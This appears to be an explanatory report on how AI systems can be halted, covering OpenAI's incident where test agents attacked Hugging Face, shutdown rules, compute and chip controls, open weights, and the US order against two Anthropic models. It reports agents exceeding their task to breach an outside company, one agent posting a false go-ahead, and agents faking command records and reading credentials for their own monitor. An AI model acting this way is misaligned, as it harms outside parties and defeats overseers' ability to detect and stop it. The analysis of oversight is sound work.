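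OpenAI's technical report largely establishes when the company stopped the agents. On when it could have stopped them, OpenAI concedes only that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. The logs would help settle that question. METR read about 1,300 transcripts, but its investigation ended with the events of 13 July, so it could not check the five and a half hours between the alert and the stop. CrowdStrike, the security company that validated OpenAI's main findings, was working for OpenAI.

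In a separate letter on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Blumenthal, 2026). In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI had said that the committee was overseeing the review (OpenAI, 2026). That does not establish whether the committee knew about the warnings in June and early July, when it could still have asked for the tests to stop.

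### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since introduced a procedure for its research systems. AI monitors read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When a monitor finds something worrying, an automated system notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment immediately. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The shorter account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts these 30 minutes from when the page is sent.

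OpenAI's rule makes pausing the default. A responder who is still unsure after half an hour should stop the run and does not need to prove that it is dangerous. The Next Web reports this correctly, but CyberScoop wrote that staff would receive alerts within 30 minutes and that unresolved issues would "automatically pause the work". Under OpenAI's rule, the time limit applies to the responder's decision, not the alert, and a person has to stop the run. OpenAI does not say what happens if that person fails to do so. It is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

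The rule would probably have changed the outcome on both 27 June and 19 July, provided OpenAI had rated the alerts as severe. In June, responders knew the alert was real, so they could not have dismissed it as false. They had considered whether the activity was bad enough to stop, but the new rule would have required them to show that nothing was wrong. In July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, before any of the agents' later actions in the table.

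The rule limits the time to verify, from the alert to the decision, but not the time to stop, from the decision until the last process has ended. OpenAI doesn't say when responders decided on 19 July, so we know only that verification took at most five and a half hours. Stopping everything related to the model took until 29 July. Staff can shorten the time to stop only with better tools, and OpenAI is building one to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

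Detection comes before either interval, and in July it took far longer than verification. The alert came on 19 July, more than eleven days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after it understood the incident, and the monitors may do worse on new kinds of behaviour.

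In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company behind the agent received no alert and learned of the access only weeks later. The 30-minute rule could not have helped, because the 30 minutes start only when someone receives a page. After several weeks, the agent's run has probably ended, so there may be nothing left to stop. The company can still revoke stolen credentials and tell the people affected, but it can't undo the access. If the portal's operator had noticed first, it might have blocked the agent itself, as Hugging Face did.

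### Shutdown without a person

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for less serious ones. The main advantage of automatic shutdown is speed. On 11 July, working credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. If a monitor had paged staff at the first extraction and they had used their full half-hour, the pause would have come four minutes after the credentials appeared. OpenAI's November rules on automatic stops during training are a first step.

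A monitor will also stop some harmless work. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, so each day it stops nine dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous run prevents, on average, more than eleven times the harm that a false alarm causes. A false alarm may waste a few hours of computing if it stops a test whose progress engineers have saved. It could do much more harm in a system like the bank's payment agent, where a sudden halt leaves suppliers unpaid and records half changed. This is a reason to start automatic shutdown with research systems, and to pause a single run before shutting down everything that uses the model.

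OpenAI sets the threshold for how suspicious an agent's behaviour must be before the shutdown starts, decides which kinds of behaviour count as severe, and approves the restart. An automatic stop does not depend on a tired engineer who might hesitate at night. But management can still raise the threshold if false alarms delay an important training run, so the safeguard is optional for OpenAI.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence that the trigger depends on. METR found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts that agents had faked the record of a command or its result. These fakes were small tests, and the setup steps remained visible. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both can be true only if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI missed these cases. The secrets that agents read on 19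 July also included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI plans to use several independent controls, which should help because an agent would have to defeat all of them.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as "less monitorable". He added that safety researchers had warned that changes to its chain of thought could make abuse harder to detect. If so, a shutdown trigger that relies on reading an agent's reasoning will become less dependable as models become more capable.

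### The off-switch game

All these procedures are meant to stop an agent from outside. Another approach is to build a machine that has a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, examines when a machine would have such a reason. In the paper's model, a machine is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off has a value of 0.

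Suppose the machine thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better because the human knows whether the action is good, and will allow it if it is or press the switch if it isn't. The machine gains 4 by letting the human decide, and would lose that gain if it disabled the switch.

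The result depends on several assumptions. The machine's objective must be to satisfy the human's preferences, and it must be uncertain what those are. The human must know the value of the action and choose accordingly. Waiting must have no downside, and the switch must work.

If the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability *e* whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong. A machine that is 95% sure its action is good should wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous, because a machine that is wrongly certain its action is good has no reason to wait for the human's decision.

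The agents in the July incident did not meet the first assumption, since they were mostly pursuing a passing score. Several noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond their task, but continued anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and waited for permission, as it should under the model. Another agent, which had no right to give that permission, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent noted in its reasoning that "GO authorization arrived" and continued.

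The model includes only one human, so it cannot be used to determine who should hold the switch. In practice, people disagree about what an action is worth. If continuing a test is worth +10 to the developer and −30 to the company whose systems it damages, a developer holding the switch would leave the test running unless the developer also counted the other company's loss. The human in the model also has both the relevant knowledge and the means to act on it. At OpenAI, by contrast, one team had seen the message board in May, the on-call staff had the alert in June, and other leaders dealt with the incident in July.

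## Chips, cloud services and published weights

On-call procedures and automatic shutdowns work only as long as the developer wants them to. Running a model requires computing power (compute), so the companies that make the developer's chips and own its data centres could stop the model without the developer's agreement. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough compute can run a copy, and no single supplier can stop all the copies.

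### Why compute gives leverage

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) attribute the leverage of controlling compute to four of its properties. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because sellers can withhold physical chips, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and know how fast each type works. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When they wrote, the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

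These properties help much more to control who can train a model than who can run one. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, would take up 500 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of four of Nvidia's H200 chips, so a single eight-chip server can run a copy. Training the same model could take tens of thousands of chips. Serving millions of customers also takes many chips, but a criminal group needs only its own copy. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls will work less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to obtain.

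Suppliers and governments have, or might one day have, five ways to use this leverage. The speeds in the table are estimates.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can stop | How fast | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Chipmakers; governments, through export licences | New data centres, and so future models | Months to years | Yes |
| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud company | Everything the customer runs there | Minutes, unless the contract requires notice | Yes |
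| Limiting capacity | The cloud company or the data centre's landlord | Large training runs and growth in use | Days to months | Yes |
| Checking chips' location | The chipmaker and the data centre's operator; US auditors can ask for results | Nothing directly, but it can expose smuggled chips | Minutes to locate a chip, much longer to act on it | In part |
| Disabling chips remotely | Whoever holds the switch's keys | Anything that runs on the chip | Seconds, or whenever a licence expires | Only as a proposal |

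### Refusing to sell chips

Nvidia can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, and the US government can block a sale that Nvidia wants to make. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has said it stopped selling China H200s, the most advanced chips it had a licence to ship there. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would bar sales of the next generation, Blackwell, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Stopping sales doesn't affect the chips a customer already has. The customer can keep running its existing models and falls behind only as competitors buy newer hardware.

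Another bill, the Match Act, would require ASML and similar companies to get US permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. The machines need maintenance, so this would give Washington some power over equipment already in place, but any effect on the supply of chips would probably take months or years.

Smuggling weakens all of these controls. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that one intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that around $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The prosecutors also say the smugglers set up replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

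A company can also avoid an export ban by renting chips abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Exporters therefore have to know who will use the chips as well as where they will be.

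### Suspending an account or limiting capacity

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes by revoking its logins or shutting down its servers. A data centre owner can similarly cut off a cloud company by ending its contract. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 the owner of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer.

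Contracts can make this much slower. Since May 2026 Anthropic has rented computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. The agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at $1.25 billion a month and run to May 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. But after the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term so it could take back the capacity if its own needs grew, as The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) reports. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". If a developer can find other chips, 90 days is long enough to move much of its work to them.

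The contract may also give SpaceX a faster way to end the arrangement. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) describes a reported clause that lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's model, Claude, "engages in actions that harm humanity". NDTV takes this to mean that Musk can cut Anthropic off at any time. If the clause exists, it matters a great deal who decides whether Claude has caused such harm. SpaceX would be a poor judge because it develops a competing model, Grok.

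Limiting a developer's computing capacity is milder, but the developer still decides what to give up. It might slow its largest training run, or keep that run going and cut safety tests or service to the customers who pay least. When Anthropic gained the Memphis chips, it immediately raised customers' usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool. It would probably tighten those limits again if it lost the chips. A cap on capacity can therefore reduce how widely people use a model without making any single use safer.

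Governments that want to run a model face the same shortage. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told congressional leaders in May 2026 that the federal government had invested too little in computing capacity of its own (Lehane, 2026). He cited one exception, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had run OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI sells models to the government and would gain from the investment he proposed. Still, an agency that rents its chips needs its cloud company's cooperation to deploy a model, even if its contract with the developer allows the deployment.

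### Checking where chips are

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The operator can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also has to prove its identity with a cryptographic key, or a different machine could answer in its place. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports such checks, notes that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100 chips. The checks identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes.

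Nvidia already offers tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that sends data from their servers, including location, to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that customers could decline to install it, which made it a weak defence against smuggling. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had since begun requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use the software. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require it of all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

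Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Checking location also has a limit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, because a chip can be where it should be while a company in another country uses it remotely.

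### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of check on exported chips. The first version of the Chip Security Act would have required location checks within 180 days (Representative Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 no longer required location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

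*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. Timed location checks would qualify, as would regular audits at the buyer's site or regular statements from a trusted American operator that it can account for all its chips. The department could waive the rules, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and other conditions were met.

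*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the bill, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act into its version of the annual defence act. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include all three in the final text. They were not yet law on 4 December, when Eastland reported that the defence act still had to pass. Congress has passed that act every year for more than 50 years, so the bills' chances look good.

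The Chip Security Act would do little to stop a dangerous model in the United States. It is meant to keep chips away from China, and Huizenga's version of the bill exempts chips located in the United States, including those that Anthropic rents in Memphis. A developer could comply fully while running any model it liked.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote off-switch, and it opposes adding one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued in August 2025 that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a single weakness to attack in every chip. It also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign buyers may not want chips that the US government could turn off. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors only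 days before it made its argument.

Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chipmaker from building one. A clause on interpretation states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill leaves the department's other export powers as they are. The Action Fund, which supports the bill, goes further than this text when it replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

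The objection was stronger against an earlier draft, which told the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ones that could slow or disable a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticised that version, warning that chip security mechanisms could introduce vulnerabilities. Nvidia's industry group had also called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia weakened that argument when it made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Its argument against an off-switch still holds, because software that only reads data would do much less damage if misused than a switch would.

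Sastry and colleagues discuss remote enforcement as one of several exploratory ideas on which they disagree. In the version that HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes, each AI chip would carry a small extra processor holding a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the regulator stopped renewing the licence, the chip would stop working. An owner could defeat a switch that waits for a shutdown signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but disconnecting a licensed chip would also cut it off from the renewals it needs to keep working.

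The length of the licence would determine how quickly the regulator could stop a model. With a 30-day licence, a dangerous model could run for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would let the regulator act quickly, but a failure of its servers, or a hacker who broke into them, could shut down hospitals, banks and AI developers within hours. Licensing would give the regulator real power over chip owners, but somebody else would then have to control the regulator.

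### What a cloud company can see

To use compute for safety, a supplier has to know when a model is dangerous, but a company that rents out servers learns little about what the models on them do. It can see how busy the chips are, how much power they use and how much traffic goes to which addresses, but it usually cannot read the prompts, the outputs or the model's reasoning. Developers encrypt much of this, partly to stop the cloud company or a thief inside it from copying their weights. This encryption also makes outside supervision harder. A test that goes badly wrong, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, could look from outside like ordinary heavy use, except perhaps for some odd network traffic.

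A cloud company can cut off services without looking at the customer's content, as Microsoft said it did in 2025. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. About seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records. Microsoft could have cut off the services at any point, but it acted only after a newspaper investigation and a review that took weeks. In an emergency that lasts hours, a cloud company would probably need a warning from someone who could see what the model was doing.

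A cloud provider sees more when it sells access to a model than when it only rents servers to the developer. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, Amazon runs Claude and other models for its customers and uses automated checks for abuse. It can withdraw one model from Bedrock and leave the others running. This is more precise than cutting off a developer's servers, but it would not affect customers who buy directly from the developer.

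Contracts also limit what suppliers can do. Amazon's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use threatens security or could expose Amazon to liability. Large developers negotiate their own agreements, most of which are confidential, so outsiders rarely know whether a supplier may end service over a safety concern. A government order would reduce a supplier's risk of owing damages. A treaty that relied on monitoring compute would work only if suppliers had the right to inspect how customers use it and to act on what they found.

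Controlling compute gives a supplier only one of the three powers over a model, the power to halt it. The supplier cannot retrain the model or judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and it cannot release the model without a copy of the weights and permission to use them. It can therefore enforce a safety decision, but someone else has to make that decision well.

### Supplier, investor and competitor

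The largest suppliers may not be neutral enough to make it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus shows that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to the company, compete with it and resell Claude. The stakes in the table are the most recent figures available for each company, but new share sales may have changed them.

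| Company | Investment in developers | What it supplies to them | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A share of Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens of per cent (estimate, June 2026) | Cloud services and chips; resells Claude | Nova |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic (June 2026) | Cloud services and chips; resells Claude | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); a pledge of up to $5 billion to Anthropic (November 2025) | Cloud services; resells Claude and OpenAI's models | MAI |
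| Nvidia | A pledge of up to $10 billion to Anthropic (November 2025) | Most of the chips that the others use | Nemotron, with published weights |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from Fortune (2026), which put Amazon's stake at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion when Anthropic was worth $965 billion. That stake gives Amazon a strong reason to keep Claude running, even if Amazon's engineers have doubts about a particular model. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic and would gain if Claude went offline for a month. Outsiders can't tell which interest would prevail in a given case. Amazon also played a part in the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline.

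Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much capacity they give it. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023.

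Suppliers also depend on their customers for revenue. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its filings show agreements worth up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing power (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). If SpaceX ended the Memphis lease, it would lose $1.25 billion a month until it found another use for the chips. It might find another use quickly, since it was training its own Grok-5 at one of the two sites. A supplier is most likely to cut off a developer when it needs the chips itself, whether or not the developer's model is safe.

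### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model or stop others from running it, because anyone can download the files, move them to another country and run them on their own server. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum about a week after the release. By the time Meta asked websites to remove links to them, people around the world had made copies.

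Removing the safeguards from a copy is also cheap. Its holder can train it further on a small number of examples in which it obeys harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gade and colleagues, who undid the refusal training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. The holder can also leave out any filters and monitoring that the developer recommends.

Several other parties can still make an open-weight model harder to use:

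- Hosting sites, where most people download weights, can delete a model's page or restrict access to it. This reduces the number of new copies and stops casual users, but anyone who already has the files can upload them elsewhere.
- Licences can forbid certain uses and allow the developer to sue. A large company will usually comply, whereas an anonymous criminal will not. Many open-weight models carry licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use and give the developer little basis to object.
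- Cloud providers can remove the model from their catalogues and suspend customers who misuse it. This is the strongest of the three because few people own a server that can run the largest models. It fails against a group that owns one, and it depends on the provider noticing what a customer is running.

None of these parties can order a general halt. They could reduce the number of people using a dangerous model from, say, a million to a few thousand, which would prevent a lot of ordinary crime. It would do much less against a rare, determined attacker, who is more likely than most users to be among those who remain.

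### How long a halt holds a capability back

Open-weight models also limit what a developer achieves by halting a closed one. If an open model can soon do the same things, the halt only delays the wider spread of that capability. The length of the delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI estimated four to eight months in a December 2025 report. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap may have changed since.

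If open models trail by *L* months, and a developer halts its model *a* months after it reached a new capability, the halt keeps that capability out of open hands for roughly:

*L* − *a* months

If open models lag by four months, a developer that halts its model one month after reaching a capability gains about three months before an equivalent model is public. If it waits five months, it gains nothing, because an equivalent is already public. Counting from October 2026, when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a comparable open model would arrive in January 2027 with a three-month lag, or in June 2027 with an eight-month lag.

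This is only a rough guide, because an average over many benchmarks may be wrong for any one danger. Open models could be further behind in hacking than in mathematics, or closer. Developers can also train an open model partly on the outputs of a better one (distillation). If they rely on this, halting the better model early will slow them down and lengthen the lag. But a rival's closed model may reach the same level before any open one does, though a regulator could at least order that rival to stop as well.

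A delay of a few months can still be useful in cybersecurity if it lets software makers repair unreported flaws, such as the two that Astra found, before attackers get a similar model. It would help much less with a danger that takes years to defend against, such as a new biological weapon.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights see it as partly a benefit that a published model cannot be recalled, because nobody can take it away from a hospital, a newspaper or a small country that depends on it. A customer of a closed model can lose it through a decision by the developer, the cloud company or the US government, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. The hypothetical bank from earlier could run an open model in its own building and keep its payment agent working despite any such decision. It would still need chips, but a company that already owns them does not need anyone's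 permission to continue.

Published weights also let outside researchers examine a model without asking its developer. They can test whether its safeguards work, look for hidden behaviour and repeat each other's experiments on the same model. With a closed model, the developer can change the weights between two experiments or withdraw access from a critic. Published weights also let users keep private data on their own machines. These advantages are substantial, and for a model that can do little serious harm they probably outweigh the inability to recall the weights.

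The case for waiting to publish a model grows stronger as models become more dangerous, because a developer can delay publication but cannot reverse it. Suppose that publishing a model is worth 10 if it proves safe and −200 if it makes a serious attack possible, which the developer thinks has a 2% chance of happening. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8. Now suppose the developer first offers the model through its own interface for six months. The wait reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, but it shows whether the model is dangerous, and if it is, the developer halts it before anyone does serious harm. Waiting has an expected value of 0.98 × 8 = 7.84.

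Waiting has a higher expected value here, although publishing at once also has a positive one. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of serious harm falls below about 1%. The calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, since six months of testing may miss the danger and an attacker may act through the interface in the meantime. It also assumes that no other developer publishes an equally capable model during those six months. If one does, waiting no longer keeps the capability from anyone, and the people who wanted independence from a single supplier will already have it.

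## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A government can halt a closed model worldwide by compelling only its developer. The US government did this on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that letting foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, required a licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. No federal law expressly gave officials the power to shut down an AI model. The Commerce Department relied instead on export-control law, which mostly governs goods, software and technical information that leave the country.

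### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both came from the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A single unnamed source close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved its deployment, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

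The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that, until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or give any "foreign person" anywhere access to it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. By midnight it had disabled both models, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

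Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides negotiated for another two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been available to the public for three days before going offline for more than two weeks.

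### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Opening an account takes little more than an email address and a form, and neither shows citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network. A foreign engineer in San Francisco would also have an American internet address.

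Even a very good check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If, for example, 100 million foreign nationals used Fable, and Anthropic could have built a check in one evening that stopped 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still have had access, and each might have counted as a violation. Switching the models off lost Anthropic revenue and annoyed its customers, but it avoided the risk of prosecution.

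The government could still have written a narrower order. The 26 June letter named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check nationalities one by one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had warned earlier that controls on a model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that Anthropic's complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The difficulty of checking nationality is enough to explain the complete shutdown, although a worldwide outage did put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have.

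The Commerce Department claimed the legal authority to restrict access to the two models but did not take them offline itself. Anthropic, which had the practical ability to do so, carried out the order within hours while disputing the reasons for it.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The dispute was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that this made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

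Other officials gave similar accounts. One blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

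Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, in which a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if narrow bypasses were grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

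In a post on 30 June, Anthropic said the report came from researchers at Amazon, which is its investor, supplier and competitor. It also said that in one case Fable had not only found a flaw but written code showing how to exploit it, which its first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. According to the post, all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

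These tests bear on only part of the disagreement. They suggest that what Amazon demonstrated gave an attacker nothing new, but they don't show what the same technique might have drawn out of Fable on harder targets. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
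- how easily others can find it

Anthropic's evidence supports a low score on the first. Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon depends more on the second, and neither side has published a test of that.

The government published no technical assessment, and outsiders could verify little. According to R Street, a cybersecurity researcher who read the findings said that Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position, but signatories did not need to have seen the evidence.

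The government's most serious charge, that Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable, is even harder to check because neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions such a request. Anthropic may have declined because it thought the finding was trivial, which would fit both accounts. Whether that was reckless depends on how serious the bypass was.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, might settle the question. When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The two claims are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but CAISI's view as Anthropic reports it makes an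 emergency recall harder to justify.

### How one letter created a licence requirement

US export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that Kessler runs, administers them through rules called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company checks a published list to see whether its product needs a licence. A rule from January 2025 would have added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

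BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without a draft rule or public comments. BIS had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

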